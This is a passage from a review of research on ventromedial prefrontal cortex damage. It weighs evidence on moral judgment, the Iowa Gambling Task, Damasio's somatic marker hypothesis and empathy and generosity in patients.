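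Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza, a co-author of the 2019 survey of cases, proposed that the loss is more specific, and that the patients lack prosocial feelings such as compassion and guilt but keep other emotions, including anger. Their evidence includes the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do. General emotional flatness can't explain this, because an unemotional player would take the money. A loss of compassion with anger left intact can explain the patients' choices in both the game and the dilemmas, and Koenigs and colleagues explain the two results in much the same way.

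*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* similarly attributes the patients' answers to weak empathy for the victim. But every personal dilemma contains both a repellent act and a victim, so we cannot tell from the answers alone which of the two the patients fail to respond to. Damasio doesn't separate them either. In USC Dornsife's *Moral Judgment Fails Without Feelings*, he describes the normal aversion as rejection of the act combined with compassion for the person.

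The patients' normal answers to the impersonal dilemmas are hard to explain by reduced compassion alone, since the man on the side track is as much a victim as the man on the bridge. Perhaps compassion rarely changes anyone's answer to the impersonal dilemmas. The patients must also give some weight to other people's welfare in their answers, because otherwise they would have no reason to save the five.

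Could the patients instead have a gap in their moral understanding, so that they no longer see what is wrong with killing someone by hand? Their refusals in the low-conflict cases count against it. So does the fact that thoughtful people defend the utilitarian answer. *Cold or calculating?* sets out the quarrel: critics put such answers down to deficient feeling, while utilitarians say that they have merely examined their gut reactions and rejected some of them. The study itself links the answers to less activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, part of the vmPFC, and interprets this as a weaker aversion to harming. Even so, the cause of an answer doesn't settle whether the answer is correct. An unusual rate of utilitarian answers is therefore poor evidence that somebody has stopped knowing right from wrong. (Some philosophers doubt that the patients' answers are genuine moral judgments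 at all, a dispute that belongs with the question of motivation.)

How the vmPFC produces the effect is also unsettled. Koenigs's team took their result to fit a theory in which quick emotional reactions and slower conscious reasoning both shape moral judgment, with the vmPFC serving only the emotional side. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of that theory, reports an objection based on the same six patients. Joshua Greene, the theory's best-known defender, had placed the mental control needed for utilitarian answers near the front of the prefrontal cortex, in an area that the critique counts as damaged in all six. Losing that control should have made such answers rarer. The objection challenges where Greene located the control more than the idea that emotion makes people reject such answers. In *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*,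 Hu and Jiang (2014) still considered the region's exact function poorly specified and proposed that it regulates emotion.

### Failed attempts to harm

The patients' lenient judgments of failed attempts to harm are harder to attribute to a respectable moral theory. Young and colleagues tested nine vmPFC patients, seven patients with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. They used everyday settings such as a restaurant instead of runaway boxcars, and asked participants to rate someone else's action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible) rather than say what they would do themselves.

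Each story came in four versions, depending on whether the main character expected to cause harm and whether harm followed. Discover's *When is attempted murder more acceptable than harming someone by accident* retells one of the stories. In two versions, Dan, a scientist, knows that a broken switch has filled his laboratory with deadly viruses, but he sends a visitor in anyway. He succeeds in causing harm if the visitor dies and fails if the visitor somehow survives. In the accidental version, Dan doesn't know about the switch and the visitor dies, and in the harmless version nothing is wrong.

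The vmPFC patients rated accidents, successful attempts and harmless acts normally, but they rated failed attempts as more permissible than either comparison group did. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents. On average, then, they judged trying and failing to poison someone as more permissible than poisoning a friend by mistake. The comparison groups tended to rate accidents as more permissible than failed attempts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

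The patients did recognize the intention. They still judged a failed attempt more harshly than a harmless act, and those two versions differed only in what the character believed. They knew that Dan meant harm but gave his intention too little weight once the visitor had survived. Young's team suggest that vmPFC patients react weakly to anything they must infer or imagine, including an intention, so they rely on the outcome, which the story states plainly.

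That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure emotion during the task or separately test how well the patients understand other people's beliefs. Five of the nine had also taken part in the 2007 study, so the evidence for the two main exceptions to normal judgment comes partly from the same people. The findings on accidents also conflict. Young's nine patients judged accidents as other people did, but *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes vmPFC patients as misjudging both accidental and attempted harm.

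The review draws the broad conclusion that the patients cannot foresee the future effects of their actions or respond emotionally to them. The skin responses give some support to the claim about emotion. The claim about foresight fits badly with EVR, who mentioned consequences more readily than healthy people, and with the dilemmas, where the patients' approval depends on seeing that more people will live.

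### Faces, gestures and cartoons

In all these experiments, the patients received the important facts in words, except for EVR's cartoons. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2005 study of 20 patients, relied mainly on drawings. The researchers objected that claims of intact social knowledge came from single cases or very small samples. Most of their patients were men wounded by bullets or shrapnel in the Vietnam War.

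The patients took a shortened version of the Tests of Social Intelligence, with 37 items in four parts. They did badly at matching drawings of faces, gestures and postures that expressed the same feeling, and at choosing the missing panel of a cartoon strip, which requires working out what the characters think and feel. They did about as well as healthy people on a part about how the meaning of a phrase such as "please" changes with the speaker and listener. They also scored in the normal range at predicting what would happen next in a cartoon.

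The healthy volunteers averaged 24.6 out of 37. The ten patients with vmPFC damage on both sides averaged 17.8, and the ten with damage on one side averaged 20.6. The difference between the one-sided group and the volunteers fell just short of significance. Guessing would have produced about 11. A general difficulty with picture stories doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Among patients whose damage lay outside the vmPFC, total scores were closely related to scores on an intelligence subtest that involves putting pictures in order, but in the vmPFC group the two were only weakly related.

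The later patients passed cartoon prediction, the same test that EVR had passed fourteen years earlier. Saver and Damasio did not give EVR either of the parts that the later patients failed. The two studies therefore agree wherever they overlap, but EVR's normal score does not show whether he could read facial expressions. The 2005 researchers also mention a woman with a traumatic orbitofrontal injury who failed cartoon prediction, along with the phrases and the missing panels.

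A patient known as R.M., who had lost parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and the front of the temporal lobe on both sides, had a more specific failure. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues gave him two kinds of reasoning problem, closely matched in form and difficulty. He was impaired on problems about social exchange, which require spotting a cheat who doesn't return a favour, but could still reason through the other kind. A person can evidently lose part of their social reasoning without a general decline in logic. R.M.'s damage went well beyond the vmPFC, so we can't tell from his case which of the lost regions mattered.

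### From a described case to a real one

In the clinic, the examiner tells the patient things he would have to notice or work out for himself in everyday life. When EVR heard about the bank teller, he was told in one sentence that the teller had paid out too much and that the customer had noticed. A real customer has to count the notes, perhaps while distracted, and recognise without prompting that a question of honesty has come up. The stories about Dan likewise state what he believes. In life we usually have to guess people's beliefs from their faces, voices and past behaviour, and many vmPFC patients are poor at reading faces.

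This may help explain why some patients are tactless. In the 2005 study, patients who scored lower on the drawings also tended to behave worse during testing, as judged by a researcher, although the link was not statistically significant within the vmPFC group alone.

Misreading faces cannot explain EVR's bankruptcy, though, because his friends warned him about his business partner in words, the form in which he handled social problems best. Damasio thinks EVR's reasoning went wrong later, when he had to choose. The moral interview was the only task that had asked him to decide what someone should do, while the others required him only to list options or predict events. After one session in which he had thought of plenty of workable solutions, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

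Damasio adds that a real situation, unlike a test question, changes as a person responds to it. If EVR had tried one of his ideas for calming an angry spouse, she would have answered, and he would have needed new ideas after each reply. Real decisions also take hours or weeks, during which a person must keep the relevant people and facts in mind. Saver's tasks condensed all this into a few minutes of talk because they were meant to measure what EVR knew and whether he could retrieve it.

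EVR therefore did well on rules, the reasons behind them and the likely results of breaking them when someone else described the case. Judging by the larger groups, patients are less reliable at judging someone who intended harm but caused none, and at recognising what other people feel. The studies did not follow patients outside the laboratory to see whether those who could state a rule noticed when it applied and, if so, whether they followed it.

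## How is emotion supposed to turn knowledge into choice?

Elliot could think of several ways out of an awkward situation, say where each would lead, and still not know what to do. Damasio attributes this to a loss of the emotional signals that normally push people toward some options and away from others while they are still thinking. He named these signals somatic markers, after the Greek word for body, because he thinks emotion consists mainly of changes in the body or in the brain's representation of it.

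In the 1880s, William James and Carl Lange argued that emotions arise from perceiving changes in the body, so that we are afraid of a bear because we run from it. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2005), describes Damasio as extending the body's influence from emotion to decision-making.

His hypothesis combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. Emotion might help people choose even if the signal doesn't come from the body. And even if bodily signals guide choices in a card game, losing them might not explain why a man neglects his family.

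### From a bad experience to a quick refusal

Damasio (1996) reached the idea by elimination in *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex*. The patients' knowledge, intellect, language, attention and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) seemed normal, but their emotions did not. He inferred that the emotional defect played an important part in their bad decisions, and then worked out what must happen in a healthy brain.

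Suppose a woman lends her savings to a charming acquaintance, who disappears with them. When she finds out, her heart pounds and her stomach turns. Many parts of her cortex store the facts. Damasio proposes that the vmPFC stores a link between this kind of situation and the bodily state that came with it. The link allows her brain to bring that state back, though it contains neither the facts nor the feeling.

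Years later another charming man offers her a share in a business. As she imagines handing over the money, she remembers the earlier loan. Almost at once, the link in the vmPFC activates the amygdala and other structures that control the body's automatic reactions, and they produce a rough copy of the old bodily state. Brain areas that represent the body, chiefly the insula and the somatosensory cortex, register the change. Damasio calls this route the "body loop". He also describes a shortcut, the "as-if body loop", in which signals from the vmPFC go straight to the areas that represent the body. Those areas then behave as if her heart were pounding. He thinks the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but people may now use the shortcut more often.

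Her brain now represents the bodily state together with the thought of investing, and this marks the investment as a bad option. If she notices the state, she has a gut feeling against investing. If she doesn't notice it, it can still bias her thinking, perhaps through chemical messengers such as dopamine, and she may turn the man down without quite knowing why. Because a marker can influence a choice without being felt, Elliot's report that he no longer felt stirred by disturbing subjects is only indirect evidence that he had lost his markers.

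In Damasio's account, markers support reasoning but do not replace it. They rule out some options early, favour others and help the person keep the promising ones in mind, which leaves fewer advantages and drawbacks to compare. He thinks people need this help most when the future is very uncertain and their own past experience is relevant, as it often is in business and personal life.

Damage to the vmPFC breaks the link between a type of situation and the bodily state that used to go with it. The patient can still recall the facts, and his body can still react. A sudden bang makes him sweat as it would anyone else, because such simple stimuli reach the amygdala by a route that bypasses the cortex. But thinking about a complicated social situation no longer brings back the bodily state. Without markers, Damasio writes, the options become "virtually equalized", and the patient has to work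 through them all by logic.

This would explain why Elliot spent an afternoon considering how to sort documents. Damasio also counts random and impulsive choices as a related pattern, which would explain why Elliot rushed into business with a disreputable partner. A hypothesis that allows for both indecision and rashness is consistent with almost any life that goes wrong, so the support for it has to come from experiments.

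### Pictures, loud noises and familiar faces

Damasio, Tranel and Damasio tested whether emotional material still produced bodily reactions in the patients (*Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically to social stimuli*, 1990). They found that the patients responded abnormally to socially meaningful stimuli but normally to simple ones such as a loud noise.

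Damasio later described how he and his colleagues compared patients with damage on both sides of the vmPFC, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, and healthy people. The researchers measured skin conductance responses while everyone looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes and abstract patterns, and emotionally charged ones, such as mutilated bodies and scenes of social catastrophe. The healthy people and the patients with damage elsewhere responded to the charged pictures and barely at all to the neutral ones. The vmPFC patients did not respond to the charged pictures. They did respond when they heard loud noises or took a deep breath, so their sweat glands and the nerves that control them were working.

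This is the split between simple and complex stimuli that Damasio's account predicts. But all the vmPFC patients he and his colleagues chose also made bad decisions in everyday life, so the experiment can't show whether weak responses go with the bad decisions or just with the damage.

The patients responded appropriately when they had to describe the pictures, so the deficit also depended on the instructions. Dunn and colleagues, citing a 1991 chapter by Damasio's team, also report that telling the patients to look carefully reduced the deficit. If the damage had destroyed every link between such scenes and the body, no instruction should have helped. Perhaps part of the link survives but needs more attention to activate it, or perhaps describing a scene engages other parts of the brain. Dunn's team mention a third possibility, that apathy may keep the patients from engaging with a picture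 enough to react unless someone makes them. Under any of these explanations, the deficit is still harmful in ordinary life, where nobody tells the patients to look carefully or describe what they see.

A similar split between recognition and bodily response occurs with familiar faces, and brain damage can impair either one without the other. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* reports that four patients with vmPFC damage on both sides recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces did not differ. Some people with damage further back in the brain can't say whose face they are looking at, yet they sweat more at familiar ones.

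### Four decks of cards

Looking at a picture or a face doesn't require any decisions. In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced a game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, that requires a long series of them. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards that look the same. The aim is to make as much profit as possible by turning over one card at a time from any deck. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player does not know this in advance.

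Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. Two decks pay twice as much per card as the others but lose money in the long run.

| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total pay from ten cards | Total penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (risky) | $100 | five | $1,000 | $1,250 | –$250 |
| B (risky) | $100 | one, of $1,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | –$250 |
| C (safe) | $50 | five | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
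| D (safe) | $50 | one, of $250 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from the risky decks would lose $2,500, more than the loan. A player who took them all from the safe decks would gain $2,500, and one who split them equally between the two kinds would break even.

The first study compared 44 healthy people with six vmPFC patients. Damasio reports that healthy players tried all the decks, gradually moved to the safe ones and settled on them about halfway through. The patients kept preferring the risky decks, lost the loan and had to borrow more. Healthy people improved when they played again, but Elliot played several times without learning to avoid the risky decks.

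To check whether the patients were simply greedy for large payments or indifferent to losses, the Iowa team made a version in which the good decks imposed larger penalties at once but brought still larger rewards later. Someone indifferent to losses should have done well, but the patients again chose badly. The team concluded that they suffered from "myopia for the future", an insensitivity to delayed consequences of either kind. According to Dunn and colleagues, a later mathematical model of the patients' choices gave this idea some support, because the choices depended mostly on the latest result rather than on all the results so far.

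Dunn's team judged that laboratories outside Iowa had reproduced the patients' poor play more often than not. The study of 344 patients that Schneider and Koenigs discuss also supports this finding. But poor play by itself doesn't show that emotional signals are missing.

For that, the Iowa team measured skin conductance in seven patients and a small group of healthy people as they played the game. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes Following Damage to Prefrontal Cortex* (Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, 1996) reports that both groups sweated after they won or lost. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to sweat in the few seconds before they took a card, and they sweated more before taking one from a risky deck. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses. Bechara's team called their absence "a correlate" of the patients' insensitivity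 to the future and said it was "compatible with" a loss of markers. That wording is more careful than many later summaries, and the care was justified because the experiment did not show that the sweating, or whatever caused it, had guided anyone's choice.

In 1997 the team tested whether the signals came before conscious knowledge. They stopped ten healthy players and six patients after every ten cards and asked what they thought was going on. Before the healthy players could report even a hunch about the decks, they had started to favour the safe ones and to sweat when about to choose from the risky ones. Three of the healthy players never worked out how the game operated but still played normally, while three of the patients did work it out and kept playing badly.

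Three of the six patients could say which decks were bad and still chose from them, which makes this finding the closest laboratory counterpart to the puzzle of acquired sociopathy. But three is a small number, and only about three healthy players did well without understanding the game. The knowledge the patients failed to act on was also about winning play money for themselves, which has little to do with right and wrong.

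### Did the players already know which decks were bad?

Damasio recognised that healthy players might show anticipatory sweating because they had worked out early on that a deck was bad. He thought this less likely, partly because his laboratory had found that the sweating began long before players reported any idea of which decks were good. He also argued that nobody could calculate the net results during play. When the team asked healthy people with superior memory and intelligence to keep track aloud, even they could not give the figures for each deck.

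But players don't need exact figures to see that a deck is bad, because each deck's basic payment stays the same and they only have to watch the penalties. Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the Iowa team's broad, open-ended questions had missed much of what players knew. In 2004 they had 20 healthy people play the game and asked them more detailed questions after every 20 cards. According to Dunn and colleagues, players who chose well could nearly always give a reasonably accurate account of the decks, and some partly understood them after the first 20 cards. Maia and McClelland also gave the Iowa questions to another 20 people, who played equally well, so the detailed questions had apparently not taught the first group how to win. In 2005 another team found that after 20 cards players rated the decks more accurately than chance would predict.

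The Iowa group replied, among other things, that their main claim had always been that "emotion-related signals assist cognitive processes even when they are non-conscious", not that people choose well without conscious knowledge. Dunn's team call this a retreat, since the group had earlier cited the early skin responses as evidence of a non-conscious process. But Damasio had written in 1996 that markers can be conscious or unconscious. The hypothesis can survive Maia and McClelland's result, but the game no longer provides good evidence that markers work without people being aware of them.

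The Iowa group also argued that the skin responses appear before the knowledge that Maia and McClelland detected. This is hard to establish, because the two laboratories asked different people different questions. Researchers would need to measure skin responses in the same players who answer the detailed questions.

In its last reply, the Iowa group asked why, if knowledge were enough, the three patients who understood the game kept losing. Maia and McClelland answered that a player with incomplete knowledge may sensibly keep sampling a doubtful deck to learn more about it. Their healthy players, too, had described the decks correctly more reliably than they had chosen from the good ones. Curiosity can explain some choices from a bad deck, but it is a weaker explanation for patients who had a clear idea of the game and still played it badly. With only three such patients, it would be unwise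 to conclude much from the difference.

But a patient with amnesia from hippocampal damage learned the game and improved when playing it again. Some researchers took this as evidence that emotional learning can guide choices without conscious knowledge. Dunn and colleagues reply that even if the learning was unconscious, it need not have been emotional.

If people play the game mainly by conscious reasoning, they should play worse when something else occupies their working memory. In one experiment, healthy people who had to remember a string of digits chose worse in a harder version of the game, and their anticipatory skin responses did not develop normally. But when 75 people played the original game, those who had to produce random numbers at the same time learned at about the same rate as the others. Even a clear result might not have decided between the two accounts, because Damasio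 thinks that markers work partly by directing attention and working memory to the better options.

### The same cards in a different order

Players begin by being right about the wrong decks. The risky decks pay more, and at first they carry no large penalties, so anyone going by experience would start with them. Playing well means giving up that preference when the losses arrive. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suspected that the patients found this change of mind difficult. (Psychologists call it reversal learning, and it also serves as a more general explanation of the patients' behaviour.)

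In a 2005 study, researchers rearranged the cards so that the risky decks no longer looked better at the start. According to Dunn and colleagues, vmPFC patients then performed as well as healthy people.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the patients cannot connect a deck with the losses it has caused. If they couldn't, changing the order of the opening cards should not have helped. A defender could say that the new order let them avoid the risky decks by reacting to recent losses, without looking ahead. But even that requires associating the risky decks with their penalties and staying away from them, which is close to what markers are meant to do.

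The Iowa group replied that the game involves more than reversal. They pointed again to patients who understood the decks and still chose badly, and they suggested that changing one's mind may itself require an emotional signal to stop. If so, the reversal learning that Fellows and Farah identified depends on markers and isn't an alternative explanation. Dunn's team object that reversal learning can survive damage to the amygdala, which is central to Damasio's account of emotion. The Iowa group's own version of the game with penalties first doesn't settle the question, because its good decks looked worse at the start and players still had to overcome a misleading first impression.

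### What does the sweating mean?

Most studies that measured skin conductance confirmed that healthy players sweat more before choosing from the risky decks, but researchers disagree about why. In the original game, the risky decks have larger payments and penalties as well as worse long-term results, so players may be reacting to the size of the sums. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues tested this by giving the good decks the larger sums. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them.

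The Iowa group offered two explanations, either of which could be true. The sweating might have been encouragement, since markers can signal good outcomes as well as bad ones, or it might have been a warning about large penalties, which the players overruled because they knew the deck was profitable. But if sweating can accompany an attraction, a warning that the player heeds or a warning that the player ignores, hardly any pattern of skin responses could count against the hypothesis.

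Skin responses are also slow, so it is hard to tell whether they begin before a person decides or afterwards, while the person waits for the result. When rhesus monkeys played a simpler game, the responses followed the decision and seemed to reflect the expectation of a reward. If the same is true of people, the responses could not have caused the choice.

Some people also learn the game without any such response. Dunn and colleagues describe a study in which researchers divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players showed stronger skin responses before choosing from the bad decks, but the moderate players also learned to prefer the good decks. Their bodies may have reacted in ways the researchers did not measure, such as in the facial muscles, and the game differed somewhat from the original. Still, the result makes it unlikely that everyone needs this particular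 signal.

The broader claim that emotion influences choice holds up better than the evidence from sweating. Several studies have found that people with stronger anticipatory responses play better. The early knowledge that Maia and McClelland found might be little more than a sense that one deck is good and another bad. Dunn and colleagues point out that such a conscious emotional label would fit the general idea that emotion guides decisions.

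Emotion doesn't always improve choices, however. In a 2005 study by Shiv and colleagues, vmPFC patients did better than healthy people in an investment game because earlier gains and losses affected them less. The healthy players were apparently reacting to past results that they should have ignored. Emotional reactions learned from experience can help people choose, but they can also do harm when that experience is a poor guide.

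### Does the signal have to come from the body?

If markers depend on the body, people whose brains receive less information from it should play badly. Dunn and colleagues review tests of several such groups.

The result that best supports the hypothesis comes from a study of 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord that reduces the signals reaching the brain. They were mildly impaired at the game. But when Dunn's team wrote, the Iowa group had published the study only as a conference abstract, without peer review.

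People with spinal cord injuries in the neck did as well as healthy people, even though such injuries block much of the feeling from the body. The researchers who tested them suggested that signals from the face or hormones in the blood might have been enough. The patients might also have adapted over the years by relying more on the as-if loop.

The result that is hardest to explain away comes from six people with pure autonomic failure, a degeneration of the nerves that control automatic reactions such as sweating and changes in heart rate. The hypothesis implies that they should play worse because their bodies no longer produce these reactions normally, but they did better than the comparison group. Although a small sample can hide a real impairment, it is unlikely to turn one into a significant advantage. The researchers noted that these patients still receive signals from their muscles,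 which also count as somatic in Damasio's sense.

The as-if loop does not easily resolve this problem. In a separate study, scans of 15 people with pure autonomic failure showed less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which help represent and regulate the body's state. The patients' as-if loop may therefore have been impaired as well.

Another experiment tested people with epilepsy who had implants that stimulate the vagus nerve, a major route for signals from the internal organs to the brain. They played once with the stimulator secretly on and once with it off. They moved from the bad decks toward the good ones when it was on, and from the good toward the bad when it was off. But the stimulation made no difference to their overall results, so the experiment supports the hypothesis only slightly.

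Dunn's team think it is almost impossible to block every route from the body and the as-if loop at the same time, and that the hypothesis is therefore very difficult to disprove. That seems right about the hypothesis as a whole, but it treats two claims as one. The evidence counts fairly clearly against the first, that people need changes in the body itself to choose well. The second, that they need brain activity representing such changes, remains open. It is also much harder to distinguish from the simpler idea that the vmPFC helps work out how much each option is worth, whether or not the brain represents that worth as a bodily state.

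### From bad cards to bad conduct

Even if a loss of markers explained every mistake in the card game, it might not explain acquired sociopathy. Many people who play badly show no sign of the condition. Bechara and Damasio reported that about 20 per cent of healthy adults chose more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones. In a study that compared healthy people with drug-dependent people, 37 per cent of the healthy group performed in the same range as vmPFC patients. Presumably most of these people keep their jobs and their friends, though Dunn and colleagues suggest checking how well they make decisions in everyday life.

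Researchers have also found poor play in some groups of people with many other conditions, including schizophrenia, anorexia, gambling problems and chronic pain. These conditions affect conduct in different ways, and none amounts to acquired sociopathy. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with any of the several abilities the game requires.

One patient, RMB, had left-sided brain damage that included part of the orbitofrontal cortex. RMB played the game badly but seemed to have normal feelings and bodily responses when looking at emotional pictures. Dunn's team conclude that people can fail at the game without having lost their markers. The Iowa group might answer that reacting to a picture is different from anticipating a loss. But they had used weak reactions to pictures as evidence for the hypothesis, so they can't easily dismiss RMB's normal reactions.

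The game also leaves out harm to other people, such as breaking a promise for one's own advantage, because a player who takes a card from a risky deck harms only their own balance. The 1990 paper by Damasio and colleagues describes markers as traces of punishments and rewards experienced in particular social situations. This explains imprudence directly, since someone who no longer has a bodily reaction to how badly his last reckless venture ended may well start another. It can also explain unkindness if hurting people has led to shame, guilt or a quarrel in the past and the person no longer reacts to the prospect of these. But it explains less about why anyone would be moved by another person's suffering when it has no consequences for himself.

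Elliot's failures were mostly failures of prudence, so the hypothesis fits him better than it fits the patients who were cruel. Competing explanations place the problem earlier, before any choice. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, for example, reports trouble with reading emotional expressions. A man who doesn't see that his remark has hurt someone has nothing to react to, even if his markers are intact.

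A better test would compare people with similar vmPFC damage, some who behave badly toward others and some who don't. If Damasio is right about misconduct, those who behave badly should lack anticipatory responses when about to treat someone unfairly, and the others should have them. The experiment by Moretto and colleagues on skin responses during moral dilemmas comes closer to this test than the card game does, but its victims were imaginary.

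## Have the patients stopped caring, or has something else failed?

A man who ignores his wife's distress may feel nothing about it, may not have noticed it, or may feel sorry but do nothing. The phrase "knowing without caring" doesn't distinguish these cases. Patients with vmPFC damage still enjoy things, get angry and pursue what they want for themselves, and many say they feel sympathy. Their clearest deficit is in what they will do or give up for other people.

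### What the patients still feel and want

The patients often feel only weak compassion, shame and guilt, but many get angry more easily than they did before the damage. Blair and Cipolotti's patient J.S. justified his attacks on hospital staff by complaining that people were too slow.

The patients' ability to feel pleasure seems largely intact. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews group studies of vmPFC patients' choices. When patients won money in one gambling task, they rated the experience as pleasant and their bodies responded normally. Among war veterans with penetrating head wounds, those with vmPFC damage on both sides showed no particular loss of pleasure in questionnaires or interviews. But one study found patients less happy than people with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex.

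The Ultimatum Game provides weaker evidence of excessive anger than relatives' descriptions do. The patients often reject unfair offers, but Messimeris and colleagues note that they reported only normal anger at the offers. In one experiment, the patients rejected more offers than other people when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later, but not when the cash was available at once. Perhaps a promised sum doesn't appeal to them enough to outweigh ordinary annoyance. A recent study, however, found them more willing than other people to accept unfair offers.

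### Do the patients avoid other people's feelings?

A person can fail at empathy by trying and getting it wrong, or by not trying. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, call the first a problem of ability and the second a problem of motivation, by which they mean a willingness to enter situations or frames of mind that call for empathy. Earlier studies had found that vmPFC patients were often poor at recognising emotions in faces and voices, but could not show whether the patients also preferred to avoid other people's feelings. Scheffer and colleagues predicted that the patients would prefer to avoid them.

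Researchers tested 13 patients with vmPFC damage, six of whom had it on both sides, 13 patients with damage elsewhere, and 16 healthy people. In each of two tasks, participants made 40 choices between two decks of cards. One deck required empathy and the other did not.

In the affective task, about sharing feelings, participants chose a deck and then saw a photograph of a child refugee. They had to concentrate on the child's feelings and write about them if they had chosen the FEEL deck, or write about the child's outward appearance if they had chosen DESCRIBE. In the cognitive task, about imagining feelings, they saw a moderately emotional picture and reported a positive or negative reaction to it. With one deck the reaction was their own, and with the other it was the one they imagined a stranger called Harley or Casey would have.

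| Group | Share of choices for empathy, affective task | Share of choices for empathy, cognitive task |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Damage elsewhere | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Healthy | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The patients chose empathy as often as the other participants did. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, and a second analysis, which directly measured the evidence for no difference, favoured that conclusion. Overall, participants tended to avoid empathy, especially in the cognitive task.

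Healthy people in Scheffer and colleagues' study rated the FEEL deck as much more effortful than the DESCRIBE deck, averaging 3.44 and 2.28. The vmPFC patients' ratings were closer together, at 2.88 and 2.46. The researchers suggest that empathy may feel easier to people who have trouble recognising emotion. But patients with damage elsewhere also rated the two decks almost equally, so the small difference may have little to do with the vmPFC. In one of the two analyses of the cognitive task, vmPFC patients appeared to find imagining the stranger's reaction more unpleasant than other people did. Neither kind of rating predicted how often people chose empathy.

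With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Scheffer and colleagues calculate that they could detect what they call a medium effect, but it is large by the usual conventions. They also did not test how accurately these patients empathised, so the idea that the patients are willing but unable relies on other studies. In a companion study, patients with amygdala damage also chose empathy normally. Either motivation survives both kinds of damage, or the task isn't sensitive enough to detect its loss.

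Choosing the FEEL deck also cost participants no money and did not commit them to helping anyone. Its label prompted them to consider somebody's feelings, and daily life seldom provides such a prompt. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that vmPFC patients can "talk a good game" in the laboratory and then fail to show concern outside it. Their result counts against the idea that the patients avoid other people's feelings, but someone can be willing to think about a refugee's feelings and still do nothing to help refugees.

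### Sympathetic words and small offers

Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, tested whether another person's grief would make patients more generous. They compared eight vmPFC patients with eight patients with brain damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. Participants thought they were playing the Ultimatum Game over an intercom with two men in another room, but the men's voices were recordings of actors.

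Before the first game, participants overheard their opponent chatting about everyday matters such as playing cards. Before the second, they heard a different man talk about the anniversary of his son's death. In each game, participants made 20 offers, each dividing $10.

All 16 people in the comparison groups offered the bereaved man more in total than they had offered the first man, by between $2 and $24. Of the eight vmPFC patients, four offered him less, two offered almost the same and two offered more.

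The patients had understood what they heard. When asked afterwards for their thoughts and feelings, seven of the eight used words such as "sad", "sorry for" or "compassion". So did seven patients with damage elsewhere and all eight healthy people. But raters counted these words even when they described the man's feelings instead of the writer's. One patient wrote, "He is emotional, sad, articulate", which doesn't report any feeling of the patient's own. Others clearly did report their own feelings, including a patient who wrote, "I feel compassion for him and his wife."

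Participants also rated how sympathetic and compassionate they felt before and after each conversation. Hearing about the death raised the vmPFC patients' ratings by 0.9 points more than the ordinary conversation did, compared with 2.0 points for the patients with damage elsewhere and 1.8 for the healthy people. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to show that the vmPFC patients felt as much as everyone else.

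The experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone heard the ordinary conversation first, so a change in the patients' play over time could look like indifference to grief. Also, a player in the Ultimatum Game may make a generous offer just to avoid rejection. A dictator game removes the second problem, because the other player cannot reject the offer.

In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009) had six vmPFC patients play dictator, ultimatum and trust games. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount increases before it arrives, and the second player decides how much to return. The patients gave away less than the comparison group and returned less to people who had trusted them.

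To measure the difference, Krajbich and colleagues used an economic model in which people dislike unequal payoffs. In the standard model of this kind, a player's satisfaction is:

*own payoff − envy × (how far the other player is ahead) − guilt × (how far one is ahead oneself)*

"Envy" and "guilt" are numbers that the researchers estimate from a person's choices. Suppose a player can keep $10 or split it equally. If the guilt number is 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, less than the 5 from an equal split, so the player shares. If it is 0.2, keeping everything is worth 8, so the player keeps the money. The patients' choices across all the games implied an unusually low guilt number.

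The patients had normal expectations about what other people would do, and their choices were not simply more erratic, so neither mistaken expectations nor inconsistency explains their selfishness. But "guilt" in this model describes behaviour, so a patient who kept the money and felt terrible would get the same score as one who kept it and felt fine.

### Working for someone else

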